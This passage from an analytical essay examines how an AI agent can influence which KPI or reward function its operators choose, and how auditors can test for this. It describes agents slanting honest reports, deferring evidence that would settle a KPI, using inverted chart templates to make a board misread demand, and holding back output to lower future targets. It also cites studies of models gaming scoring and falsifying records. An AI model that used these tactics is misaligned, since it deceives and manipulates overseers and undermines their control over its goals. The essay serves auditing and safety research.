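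In the other experiment, both parents always say doctor. The counterfactual agent goes to the stethoscope and earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The standard agent goes to the money without asking either parent, while its reward function is still an equal mixture, which gives it a nominal value of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking the father first would have reduced that to 0.7. Under the correct reward function, which values only the stethoscope, the standard agent earns −0.1.

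The experiments use tiny worlds in which the agent knows the odds exactly, so they don't show how often deployed agents do either of these things. The agent's refusal to ask also depends on the design choice to let an agent that asks nobody keep half of the easier goal. Organisations make this choice too, often without noticing, when they decide which KPI applies while evidence is missing.

A company would recreate the grid by scoring the support agent half on closures and half on retention until a ninety-day follow-up of its customers shows which one to use. If the agent schedules the follow-up itself and expects it to favour retention, it scores highest by never running it and working only on closures. Every figure in its reports can still be true. The committee would see only that evidence is missing, which would also happen if the agent were just busy. Auditors should therefore look for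 missing evidence that somebody could have collected. Signs of this include surveys the agent keeps deferring, pilots that end before customers could have left, and difficult cases that the agent hands to a channel nobody measures.

### Randomising what the committee reads

The definition compares policies, so the natural test is to vary the agent's policy and record which KPI the committee chooses. Ordinary records are a bad substitute because a bad quarter may lead the agent to slant its report and may also lead the committee to change the KPI. Assigning report styles to committees by coin toss makes bad quarters equally likely under each style.

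An auditor can randomise the style of the report or the agent itself. To test style, the auditor writes two reports from the same figures, for example one that opens with closures and one that opens with retention. Any difference in the KPIs chosen must come from presentation. Both reports can be honest, which makes the test easier to defend to the committee afterwards. To test the agent, the auditor deploys different versions of it at random and lets each do its work and write its own report. This test covers everything the agent does, including the studies it fails to run, so it measures riggability in the full sense, which includes proper influence. However, it doesn't separate slanted reporting from real differences in performance, which a committee ought to respond to.

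Researchers have already run trials of this kind on individuals. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 233 people to a neutral AI agent, one with a hidden objective, or one with a hidden objective and a list of psychological tactics. In hypothetical financial choices, people moved to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative agent. The figure for the neutral agent was 28 per cent in the results section and 36 per cent in the abstract. The tactics added almost nothing to the effect of the hidden objective. At least about four in five participants still found the manipulative agents helpful in these financial tasks, so asking committee members whether a report seemed fair won't reveal much.

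Counting suspicious phrases doesn't work well either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model with a covert goal, some to a model also told to use manipulative cues, and the rest read static cards. On public policy, 30.3 per cent of the instructed model's replies contained such cues, compared with 8.8 per cent for the model with only a goal, but the two were about equally effective at changing people's minds. Results also differed between policy, finance and health, and between countries, so a test on one firm's finance committee may not carry over to another firm's product team.

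The control group in those studies read static cards that also favoured one side, so the studies compare a biased conversation with biased text. An auditor who compares a slanted report with the agent's usual one has the same problem if the usual report already favours closures.

A persuasive report may also leave the decision unchanged. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a charity, after advice from an AI model, from another person or from nobody. Participants found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice. Average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is a good reason to record what the committee chooses instead of how it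 rates the report. It is little reason to think that an agent with a stake in the choice would fail to influence it, because the AI adviser in the study had no goal of its own, and when it did suggest a donation, its average suggestion was within a pound of the human advisers'.

Maier and colleagues also asked the participants who received advice to make a provisional decision first, and this strongly predicted their final decision. An auditor could similarly ask committee members, before they open the report, which KPI they favour, and so reach a firmer conclusion from the same number of meetings. However, people who have stated a view may hold on to it, in which case the test would understate how easily a normal meeting is swayed.

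Before collecting data, the auditor should decide which KPI counts as easier for the agent, based on the scores it could attain on each. The auditor must also plan to include meetings that postpone the choice, recording each under the KPI that remains in force. Otherwise the data would leave out the cases where an agent succeeded in delaying the choice by avoiding producing evidence.

### How many decisions it takes

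Trials usually accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none and aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. By these standards, distinguishing a rate of 0.5 from one of 0.9 takes about 20 decisions after each style of report, or about 25 with a correction for small samples. Distinguishing 0.5 from 0.6 takes about 390 decisions after each style.

Which of these is more realistic depends on how the influence works. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The table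 applies shifts of these sizes to a committee that would otherwise pick C half the time.

| Chance of C, straight and slanted | Where the shift comes from | Decisions per arm | Time for one quarterly committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.9 | The support agent | 20 | 10 years |
| 0.5 and 0.71 | One open conversation in Kalla | 84 | 42 years |
| 0.5 and 0.625 | Smallest shift that pays in the example | about 250 | about 125 years |
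| 0.5 and 0.6 | A modest effect | about 390 | 195 years |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | Eight weeks of covert argument in Kalla | about 39,000 | about 19,600 years |

A single committee that meets once a quarter can't run this test, because detecting even the largest effect would take ten years. That estimate also assumes that each meeting is independent of the last, which is doubtful when the same people attend and remember what they decided. A company with forty support teams, each with its own review, could detect the largest effect in one quarter. Other organisations would need to find more decisions, for example by giving individual managers a randomly chosen report and asking which KPI they would pick. This is quick, but a manager making a hypothetical choice alone may respond differently from a committee making a real one.

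The measured shift also depends on how soon managers choose after reading the report. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI persuasion moved people by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation, but by only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. From a baseline of 50%, detecting a 12.9-point shift takes about 230 decisions per arm, while detecting a 1.9-point shift takes about 10,900. If the real committee reads the report a month before it votes, a test in which managers choose immediately after reading will exaggerate the shift.

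A test with twenty decisions per arm can find no significant difference even when the agent shifts the choice enough to benefit. The auditor should therefore compare the largest shift the data still allow with c/G, the smallest shift that would make slanting worthwhile for the agent. If there is really no shift, showing with 80 per cent power that it is below 12.5 percentage points takes roughly 200 decisions per arm. If slanting has no downside for the agent, c/G is zero and no sample is large enough to rule out a worthwhile shift.

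A trial also can't cover every policy. If committees choose clearly different KPIs under two report styles, the process is riggable, at least for committees like those in the trial, but finding no difference only rules out rigging through those two styles. Processes that people can modify as they run will nearly always be riggable, so Armstrong and colleagues ask whether there could be compromise processes that are almost unriggable. For KPI choice, "almost" could sensibly mean that no one can find a shift large enough to be worthwhile for the agent.

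### What simulated committees can replace

Few real decisions are available, and language models playing the committee could supply thousands of verdicts in an afternoon. But an auditor who relied on those verdicts could easily condemn a report style that has no effect on real committees. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) review how well language models reproduce the results of experiments on people. In the largest comparison they cite, covering 156 studies, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. However, up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant with people were significant with models, and the models tended to overstate the size of effects.

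Simulated groups may also change their minds for reasons other than persuasion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), groups of six model-driven characters debated policy questions over three rounds, and between 35 and 50 per cent changed sides. But in five of the six models tested, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when the characters couldn't see one another's arguments. With one model, asking the same question again changed 16 per cent of the answers. A simulated committee that switches to ticket closure after reading a slanted report might therefore have switched without it, so the auditor would at least need a control group that deliberates with no report.

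The researchers also simulated a South Korean citizens' panel on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, using the respondents' survey records. In the real deliberation, support for resuming construction among those who took a side barely changed, from 59.3 to 59.2 per cent. The simulated panel ended with a majority for stopping under all six models. A simulation of a committee based on its members' job titles and past votes would probably be no more accurate.

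The simulations did produce a wide range of arguments for both sides, and Jang and colleagues suggest using them for that. An auditor could use a simulated committee to discover which framings of a report might matter, to find instructions that readers misunderstand, and to choose two or three styles to test in the few real meetings available. An auditor could also combine simulated and real decisions statistically, using the real ones to correct the bias in the simulated ones, but the gain so far is small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones and achieved the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. At that rate, 40 real KPI decisions supplemented with simulated ones would give the precision of about 45 real decisions.

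If a language model actually chooses the KPI or writes the scoring criteria, however, the auditor can run that same model, with the same instructions and the same kind of reports, as many times as the budget allows. Even 39,000 decisions per arm may be affordable, which would let the auditor measure a shift of one percentage point before the agent finds it.

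## Testing whether the agent can steer the choice without shifting the odds

If a trial only counts how often a committee picks each KPI, two report styles can produce the same counts even if the style decides the KPI at every meeting. This happens when the agent gets each KPI as often as before, but on different occasions. An unriggable process can allow this, because unriggability constrains only the average reward function. Armstrong and colleagues define a stricter condition, uninfluenceability, that rules it out.

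### When a fact settles the KPI

In the second causal graph, a rule η links each environment to its reward functions. A learning process ρ is uninfluenceable for a prior ξ if some such rule gives, for every reward function R and every complete history h_n,

P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h_n, ξ), summed over the environments μ.

The agent's actions can then reveal the KPI but can't make it.

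Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To prove this, take any partial history h_m and any policy π, and average the probability of R over all the ways the history could continue. Substituting the definition and changing the order of the sums gives

Σ P(R | η, μ) × [Σ P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) P(μ | h_n, ξ)],

where the outer sum runs over environments and the inner one over complete histories. The inner sum is the belief in μ that the agent expects to end up with. By conservation of expected evidence, that equals its present belief, P(μ | h_m, ξ), whichever policy it follows. The whole expression becomes

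Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h_m, ξ),

which no longer contains π. The step works because an agent learns about its environment only from what it observes, and its own decision to act one way or another is no evidence. In Bayes' rule, the policy's probability of choosing those actions multiplies the likelihood of every environment equally, so it cancels.

The proof shows that the probability of each reward function stays constant, which is slightly more than unriggability requires. In the earlier example, the agent can get a target of 50 tickets for certain, or a target of 40 or 60 with equal probability. That process is unriggable when reward is tickets minus target, but it is influenceable, because the agent controls whether the target is 50.

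### Why the converse fails

The example of the child with two unpredictable parents shows that a process can hold even the separate odds constant and still be influenceable. All four pairs of answers are equally likely, so the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. Suppose some η reproduces this process, and consider the family in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor".

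If the child asks the mother and she says "banker", two families remain equally likely, one where both parents say banker and a divided one where the father says doctor. The child is now certain to become a banker, so the probabilities η gives to banker in these two families must average 1. That requires both to be 1, so η must assign banker to the divided family. If the child instead asks the father and he says "doctor", the same reasoning applies to the divided family and the one where both parents say doctor. η must then assign doctor to the divided family, so no rule η can satisfy both cases.

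In a comment on *comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey guesses that uninfluenceability is like a treatment with no effect on any individual, and unriggability is like a treatment with no effect on average. A drug that cures one patient for every patient it harms has no average effect, so a randomised trial that only compares recovery rates won't detect the drug's effects. The analogy is loose, because unriggability must also hold after every partial history, but it explains why randomising reports isn't enough by itself.

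Standard probability bounds can be used to calculate how much steering a trial could miss. Let p and q be the chances that a committee picks ticket closure after each of two report styles. The share of meetings at which the style decides the KPI is at least the difference between p and q, and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. If both chances are 0.5, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. If both are 0.95, it is at most 10 per cent. An agent can therefore steer the most choices unnoticed when two KPIs are about equally likely to be chosen, and an auditor with limited time should probably check those cases first.

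Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show that an agent can benefit from steering the choice of reward function without shifting the odds. A coin decides which side the agent plays. On heads it plays white, and its reward function gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black, and its reward function is 1 minus that. Before the flip, the agent may swap the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function has probability one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent should swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose to an opponent who wants to win is much easier than winning.

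The two chess rewards add up to 1 in every game, so before the flip the expected reward function assigns every possible game a reward of one half, whether or not the agent swaps. However, the agent is actually rewarded by whichever function the coin leaves it with, for the game it then plays, and the swap pairs each reward function with the games where it is easiest to satisfy.

### A template that makes the board read demand backwards

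The same thing can happen with KPIs. Suppose an agent runs a company's online shop, and demand next quarter is equally likely to be high or low. The board wants the agent to work on whatever is difficult at the time. When demand is high, orders grow without the agent's help but costs are hard to hold down, so the board plans to set a cost KPI. When demand is low, costs are easy to control, so the board plans to set a growth KPI. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent would score 2 on the difficult KPI and 10 on the other.

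The agent designs the template for the board's report before anyone knows what demand will be. It can use a straight template, which plots orders, or an inverted one, which plots spare warehouse capacity. The figures in the inverted report are all correct, but spare capacity falls as orders rise, so a board that skims the page mistakes the falling line for falling demand.

| Demand | Straight template | Inverted template |
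|---|---|---|
| High (50%) | Cost KPI, agent scores 2 | Growth KPI, agent scores 10 |
| Low (50%) | Growth KPI, agent scores 2 | Cost KPI, agent scores 10 |

Each KPI comes up half the time under either template. Before the agent has chosen anything, the expected reward function is also the same under both, an equal mixture that gives 6 on every history. The process is therefore unriggable, yet the agent gets 2 with one template and 10 with the other. No η can describe this process, because the KPI for high demand would have to be both cost and growth.

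The earlier rule for when the agent gains from influence multiplies the shift in probability by the gap in attainable score, so it predicts no gain here, where the shift is zero. But that rule assumed a KPI is equally easy in every environment. Here the difficulty of each KPI depends on demand, and the template breaks the link between demand and KPI that the board wanted.

The guarantee that an unriggable process never leads the agent to sacrifice reward with certainty doesn't help much either. If using the inverted template took 7 points off the agent's score, the agent would still use it, because it would score 3 instead of 2. This isn't a certain sacrifice, because the cost KPI's best result with the inverted template (3, in low demand) is above its worst result with the straight one (2, in high demand). The guarantee rules out the inverted template only when the penalty is more than 8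 points, and the agent wouldn't use it then anyway.

*The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether readers would get a trend backwards. The study gave ten AI models pairs of charts drawn from the same data, one plain and one with a misleading design, and asked neutral questions about them. It tested eight designs with 100 pairs each. Turning the vertical axis upside down significantly changed the answers of all ten models, while cutting off the bottom of the axis changed those of seven. A significant change doesn't mean that a model always reversed the trend, and the study tested AI models that are now old, rather than board members. The results are still relevant because some directors probably read an AI summary of the board papers before they read the papers, or instead of reading them.

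Training the directors to read charts would stop this trick, since an inverted line carries the same information as an upright one to anybody who notices, but it wouldn't stop every template. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly to a fully rational judge, who knows how the investigation was designed. The judge starts with a 30 per cent probability of guilt and convicts if it reaches 50 per cent. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. A flagged defendant is then guilty with a probability of 50 per cent, so the judge convicts everyone flagged, which is 60 per cent of defendants.

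The judge's beliefs obey conservation of expected evidence throughout, because they average 30 per cent, but the verdicts don't have to. An agent that reports demand only as "strong" or "not strong", and sets the cut-off itself, has a similar power over a board that understands the report perfectly. That template would usually shift the odds, so an auditor could detect it by counting how often the board chooses each KPI, though this wouldn't reveal the inverted template.

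A common definition of influence would not detect this steering either. For Carroll and colleagues, a policy influences someone's reward function if it changes the probabilities of the reward functions they will hold over time, compared with a policy of doing nothing. If we treat the KPI as the reward function and the straight template as doing nothing, the inverted template has no influence, because each KPI still has a probability of one half. One objective they compare allows an agent to maximise reward only if it leaves those probabilities unchanged. An agent with that constraint would still choose the inverted template in this example.

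An auditor can catch the inverted template by comparing each KPI with actual demand. The board must first state which fact it means to respond to and how. The auditor then assigns templates at random, waits until demand is known, and records whether each KPI was the one the board intended. If the reversal is complete, eight meetings are enough, four with each template. The board would get its intended KPI in all four meetings with the straight template and in none with the inverted one. If the template made no difference, a split that complete would have a probability of about 3 per cent. Boards that misread only some of the time would need more meetings.

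### When the agent sees demand first

The process becomes riggable if the agent can choose the template after it has seen demand. When demand is high, the straight template leads to the cost KPI and the inverted one to the growth KPI, so once the agent knows demand is high, the expected reward function depends on which template it chooses. The agent can get the growth KPI every quarter by using the inverted template only when demand is high, or the cost KPI every quarter by using it only when demand is low.

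An agent that maximises its score inverts the chart every time instead of doing either of these. It always scores 10, as it did when it had to choose blind, and the company's records still show each KPI half the time. The agent can now fix the KPI but has no reason to do so in a way that would show up in the totals. The auditor again has to separate the quarters by demand.

A forecast is enough to make the process riggable. If the agent believes that demand has a 55 per cent chance of being high, the cost KPI has a probability of 0.55 under the straight template and 0.45 under the inverted one. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor who counts KPIs would need about 390 meetings with each template to detect that shift. The agent would gain 8 points in every quarter with an inverted chart.

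*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* argues that new information usually makes an unriggable but influenceable process riggable, using the example of the robot that reads a parent's diary. An older post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, suggests thinking of an uninfluenceable process as one that stays unriggable given all the background information about the universe. A process may therefore pass an auditor's test while the agent lacks information, then fail when somebody connects the agent to the sales database.

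### Asking the nearer parent

An agent can also steer the choice without favouring any particular KPI. Armstrong and colleagues ran their grid experiment with all four pairs of parental answers equally likely, so the robot could not improve its odds of becoming a banker. The standard agent, which accepts the first answer it receives, learns to ask the father because he is closer. It then collects either the money, for a reward of 10 − 0.3 = 9.7, or the stethoscope, for 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. By its own calculation, its expected reward is 5.2.

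The counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say, has to walk further and gets 9.5 or 0.5, an average of 5.0. But Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as correct. By that standard, the agent that asks the father averages 5.2 in the half of families where the parents agree, and gets −0.3 in the other half because it collects the wrong object. Its true average is 2.45, which is 2.55 less than the counterfactual agent's, even though its shorter walk saves it 0.2.

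When the parents always agree, both agents learn to ask the father and both get 5.2. The loss comes entirely from families where the choice of parent matters.

It also depends on counting the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer had been counted as correct instead, the shorter walk would have caused no loss. Similarly, a company that doesn't mind which of two managers sets the KPI loses nothing when its agent asks the one who replies faster. Most companies probably do mind, at least when one manager knows the customers better, but few will have told the agent that they do.

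*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes another agent with a motive to save time. It can wait for a human to confirm its reward function or pick one at random, much as the household robot could set its own switch, and the odds are the same either way. The process is uninfluenceable only if the random pick doesn't count, because that pick could differ from the human's answer. A company allows the influenceable version when it lets an agent break a deadlock between two managers by tossing a coin.

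### The same agent under another description

Theorem 4 of the 2020 paper is only a partial converse. For every unriggable process ρ there is an uninfluenceable process ρ′, with a new prior and possibly a different set of environments. After every history and action, the new prior gives each observation the same probability as the original prior does. The two processes also have the same average reward function after every complete history.

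*why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost. Suppose the ghost has already decided on the robot's career and will possess whichever parent the robot asks. The answer then reveals a fact the robot can't change. The robot sees no difference, because "banker" still has a probability of one half whichever parent it asks. Finding the ghost's diary would change the odds equally for both parents, so the robot still couldn't shift them by choosing whom to ask.

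An agent's value depends on the learning process only through the average reward function after each complete history. Since ρ and ρ′ share those averages, they have the same value function and lead to the same behaviour. An agent that prefers the inverted template under ρ will prefer it under ρ′ too, so the theorem doesn't provide a remedy.

The demand example has a ghost version as well:

| Environment | Demand after straight template | Demand after inverted template | KPI |
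|---|---|---|---|
| First (50%) | High | Low | Cost |
| Second (50%) | Low | High | Growth |

This table reproduces every probability in the original example, and the KPI in each row is the same whatever the agent does, so the process meets the definition of uninfluenceable. But in this table, the agent's choice of template changes how many people want to buy things, which nobody at the company would believe.

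Armstrong and colleagues face the same difficulty in a variant of the family story where both parents write down their answers, the child chooses one parent, and then both answers are revealed. To make this process uninfluenceable, they have to add twelve impossible environments to the four real ones. In the impossible environments, the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. All sixteen environments are equally likely, and their effects cancel out so that the child sees nothing strange.

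Sometimes the construction can use only possible environments, but then it needs odd reward functions. In the original family story, it gives 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's when both parents say "banker", the reverse when both say "doctor", and half of each when they disagree. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the average of the first and third rewards is the banker's reward, as it should be. Another solution doubles the agreed reward when the parents agree and gives nothing when they don't. No parent in the story wants either of these solutions, and a board choosing between cost and growth wouldn't recognise "one and a half times cost minus half of growth" as what it wanted.

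The theorem implies that an auditor can't tell the real process from its ghost version using logs alone, however many there are, because both predict the same record of actions, observations and KPIs. The auditor has to use knowledge from outside the logs, such as the fact that a chart doesn't change demand.

### Is there a fact that would settle the KPI?

The auditor can ask whether some fact would determine which KPI is chosen, whatever the agent did. A contract signed last year is such a fact. The number of orders also qualifies if a written rule assigns the cost KPI above a certain number and the growth KPI below it, and the count goes directly from the payment system into the rule. The board's impression of demand does not qualify, because it depends on the template. An organisation that finds no suitable fact may be able to create one by fixing the KPI in advance or tying it to what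 the organisation would have chosen without the agent's influence.

The auditor should check that the choice of KPI depends on a fact outside the agent's control. If the agent also sets prices or sends out discount codes, it can change the number of orders and so choose its KPI, even if the orders are counted accurately.

The auditor can list the possible environments in a table, one per row, and write beside each the KPI that would result from several different things the agent might do. These should include finding something out and then acting on it. If a row has two different KPIs and its environment could occur, the process is influenceable. A table without such a row is less conclusive, since the auditor may have missed an action that would change the KPI. It is more convincing if access records show that the agent can't reach the people or data involved.

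When the people who choose the KPI agree, we also need to know why. Suppose two managers have named the same KPI every quarter for three years. If both copy it from the annual budget, the budget determines the KPI, and it doesn't matter which manager the agent asks. If they just tend to think alike, they could disagree in any quarter, and the agent would then decide the KPI by choosing whom to ask.

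## Evidence that those who are measured influence the measures

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study that measures a deployed AI agent shifting its own KPIs. The best evidence that measured parties influence their measures concerns chief executives, and economists disagree about what it shows. In some AI cases, an agent's conduct changed the rules for scoring it, and in many experiments, agents gamed a KPI that nobody was going to change. Neither shows an agent steering its operators towards an easier KPI. It helps to ask of each case whether the measure could change and, if it did, whether the measured party was trying to change it.

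### Chief executives and the measures their boards choose

A chief executive's bonus usually depends on several measures, such as accounting profit and shareholder returns, and the board decides how much each counts. Morse, Nanda and Seru, in *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?* (2011), argue that powerful chief executives get their boards to shift weight towards whichever measure came out better. They can do this because they know more about the firm than the board does, and because pay contracts are too opaque for shareholders to notice the change.

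An example with invented numbers shows what this is worth. Suppose profit and the share price each have an even chance of a good or bad year, independently of each other. A good year on either measure adds 10 points to the bonus, and a bad year subtracts 10.

| Profit | Share price | Bonus with equal weights | Bonus on the better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 10 | 10 |
| Good | Bad | 0 | 10 |
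| Bad | Good | 0 | 10 |
| Bad | Bad | −10 | −10 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the average bonus rises from 0 to 5 although the company does no better. An executive can also plan for the shift. If the board always ends up paying on the better measure, an executive who puts all their effort into profit in effect chooses profit as the measure. The weights then depend on the executive's conduct, which makes the process riggable even if nobody lobbied the board.

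Morse and colleagues tested their theory on a large panel of American firms from 1992 to 2003. They used a model to predict how rigged pay would vary with performance, then looked for that pattern in actual pay. They estimated that rigging accounts for at least 10 per cent of the sensitivity of incentive pay to performance, and perhaps as much as 30 per cent. Rigging was more common in firms with uncertain prospects and less common in firms whose governance was otherwise strong. A firm whose rigged pay was one standard deviation above the mean later lost 4.8 per cent of its value and 7.5 per cent of its operating return on assets. These are associations, and boards that allow rigging probably have other failings that could explain some of the losses.

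If the result holds, it is evidence that powerful chief executives influence the choice of measure. Wan (2014), in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, argues that it does not hold. Almost all firms change their incentive contracts after the fact, whether or not the chief executive is powerful. In the original analysis, the key coefficient included this general tendency, although it is supposed to capture only the extra change at firms with more powerful executives. When Wan controlled for the average change, the coefficient fell by 55 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

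Wan also objects that newly hired chief executives often receive large one-off packages, and that a newcomer can't have rigged pay that the board set before they arrived. Wan adds that the results depend on how the analyst adjusts for industry performance and how severely they limit extreme values.

This reanalysis weakens the claim about power more than the claim that matters for KPIs. The coefficient is no longer significant, but it may still reflect a real effect, a little under half the original size. And if nearly all boards revise the terms after seeing the results, a chief executive's conduct probably affects the measures at most firms, whether or not the chief executive is powerful. Wan points out that such revisions are consistent with an optimal contract. For example, a board might discover during the year that one measure had mostly reflected a change in exchange rates. The process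 can therefore be riggable without anyone behaving improperly, as with an honest pilot study.

Pay records alone can't settle the dispute. A contract that set pay by the better of two measures from the start would produce the last column of the table without anyone influencing the measures. The same difficulty arose with the support agent, whose behaviour would look the same under a single fixed reward function. Researchers would need to see the contract terms before the results came in, and Morse and colleagues call for firms to disclose them. They concede that, even if they are right about the average, it would be hard to say which executives had rigged their pay.

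*Governance Structure and the Weighting of Performance Measures in CEO Compensation* reports that pay puts more weight on return on assets than on the return to shareholders in firms where the chief executive has more influence over governance and takeover is harder. Pay in these firms also varies less from year to year and includes more cash. Chief executives probably have more control over accounting figures than over the share price, so this looks like a move towards an easier measure. However, the study compares different firms, and something else about the well-protected ones could explain the pattern.

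The same study found no difference in the executives' total incentives, which include changes in the value of the shares they already own. An auditor who read only the bonus formula would therefore have found a difference that does not exist in their total incentives.

### Lobbying the boss and holding back output

Chief executives are an extreme case, but people at every level try to influence decisions that affect them. *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1988), gives a general account of this. Employees who spend time trying to sway a decision have less time for their work, so the organisation gets less done even if nobody lies and the manager isn't fooled. It may therefore do better to limit what employees can say about some decisions, even though they know things the manager needs.

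This is a theory of when lobbying is worthwhile, and it doesn't measure how often lobbying succeeds. It also fits AI agents imperfectly, because lobbying takes them almost no working time.

More recent research on executives covers targets as well as measures. Siegmund and Afridi's *Power and pay* reviews studies in which powerful chief executives obtained measures that were easier to satisfy or made them look better. It also cites a 2023 study by Deore and colleagues on how executives' power affects target setting and ratcheting, which means basing the next target on the last result.

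Siegmund and Afridi's own data consist of 3,629 yearly observations of large American companies from 2010 to 2019. More powerful chief executives received more total pay. They also received higher salaries, particularly where their contracts included criteria for corporate social responsibility. These findings concern the amount of pay, so they don't show that executives influenced the choice of a measure. They do suggest that a powerful person who faces a new and uncertain measure can ask for more pay that doesn't depend on any measure.

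Under ratcheting, a shop manager who has secured this year's bonus by November has a reason to hold back, because further sales would only raise next year's target. In *Target ratcheting and effort reduction* (2011), Jan Bouwens and Peter Kroos looked for this behaviour among a retail company's store managers. Managers who had sold well in the first three quarters tended to sell less in the fourth, and those who did got lower targets for the following year.

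Holding back sales to keep the next target down goes beyond gaming, because it influences the choice of target. It is probably the closest human parallel to the support agent that closes 40 tickets a day instead of 50 to keep its next target down. Some of the decline could have happened anyway, because unusually good runs of sales tend to end. But the managers did have a reason to hold back, and they only needed to know the formula to act on it.

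### When an agent's conduct changes its scoring

The same dependence appears in a commercial AI system, Composer, the coding agent that Cursor retrains on its users' responses. Composer exploited its scoring in two ways, and this led the engineers to change the scoring. In one exploit, Composer asked questions instead of making risky edits, and Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a fix. They describe each attempt to exploit the scoring as, in effect, a bug report.

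Both changes made reward harder to get, whereas Morse and colleagues suspect chief executives of arranging changes that make it easier. Nothing suggests that Composer sought either change to its reward, and its training probably couldn't have taught it to.

Users typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour, and their response determines the reward under the current scoring. By the engineers' account, an action that prompts a scoring revision gets no credit for the reward that later versions earn under the revised scoring. Training therefore strengthened the exploits because of the reward they earned immediately, and could not strengthen or weaken them based on their effect on the engineers.

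Longer tasks could create that link. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before returning to the user, who will then judge the whole result. If operators revise the scoring while a task is still running, the agent's reward for the task will include the effects of the revision. An organisation can also create the link without changing the training. For example, it might run several versions of an agent through four quarterly KPI reviews and keep the version with the highest total for the year. This would tend to select versions that happened to obtain easier KPIs, and so preserve their behaviour.

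Researchers have also automated the revision of scoring criteria. In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a rubric that other models kept rewriting. The small model answers a batch of questions, and a second model scores and diagnoses each answer, noting any sign that it exploits the rubric. A third model summarises the diagnoses, looks up what happened after similar revisions earlier in training, and then adds, deletes, rewrites or reweights criteria. The second model scores later answers against the new rubric.

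Here the reward function depends on the policy by design. If the answers exploit a criterion, the system tightens it, and if the model has mastered the current criteria, the system raises the standard. The second rule is a ratchet, so a model that planned ahead might, like the store managers, have a reason to perform slightly below its ability.

However, the training method removes most of that reason, because it compares several answers to the same question and rewards each one by how far it exceeds their average. Suppose four answers score 40, 50, 60 and 70, so the best is 15 points above the average. If an easier rubric added 20 points to every score, the best answer would still be 15 points above the average, and the model would gain nothing. An agent rewarded on its total score would gain 20 points on every answer.

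The results show no sign of harmful steering either. The best version of AMARIS scored 41.6 per cent on a set of hard science questions, compared with 38.8 for the best alternative method, and 36.0 on a medical test, compared with 33.0. If the small model had pushed the rubric towards trivial criteria, its scores on these outside tests would probably have been lower. But Wu and colleagues were comparing training methods, and good test scores can't rule out influence that did no visible harm.

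Other methods from 2026 bring the model being trained closer to choosing the criteria it is judged by. Wu and colleagues cite two that let the model propose rubrics for its own outputs. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) mentions three more, EvoRubrics, DynamicRubric and ARCO, which adapt the rubric or the evaluator while the model learns. The most relevant measurement is still the one by Yu and colleagues, who found that their model's rubrics became a worse guide for a separate judge when nothing else set the standard.

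*L3M* (2026), which describes software for agents that improve other agents, warns that an agent able to alter its evaluator, or weaken the theorem it has to prove, can raise its score "by moving the target rather than improving the system". The paper gives no measurements to support this warning. The warning also concerns an agent that can edit the measure directly, whereas most KPI committees would keep the final decision for themselves.

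To find out whether a deployed agent influences which KPIs its operators choose, researchers would have to randomise the agents or their reports and record the operators' choices, as in the trial described earlier.

### Gaming a KPI that nobody will change

Evidence of gaming is much easier to collect, because a researcher can write the KPI into the agent's instructions and count the violations. Li and colleagues did this in their 40 simulated workplace tasks. The worst model committed deliberate violations in 62.8 per cent of runs, and nine of the twelve committed violations in at least a quarter.

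Each task had two versions. One told the agent to reach the figure, and the other only explained that a good figure mattered. Removing the order did not consistently lower the rate, which fell from 69.2 to 56.4 per cent for Grok-4.20, the worst performer, but rose from 17.5 to 25.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. Afterwards, models often judged their own conduct in these runs unethical.

The KPI never changed, so this is evidence only of gaming. A model's willingness to falsify records also doesn't reliably predict its willingness to slant a report. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, but a model that never breaks a rule can still put its most flattering true figures first, because few organisations forbid it.

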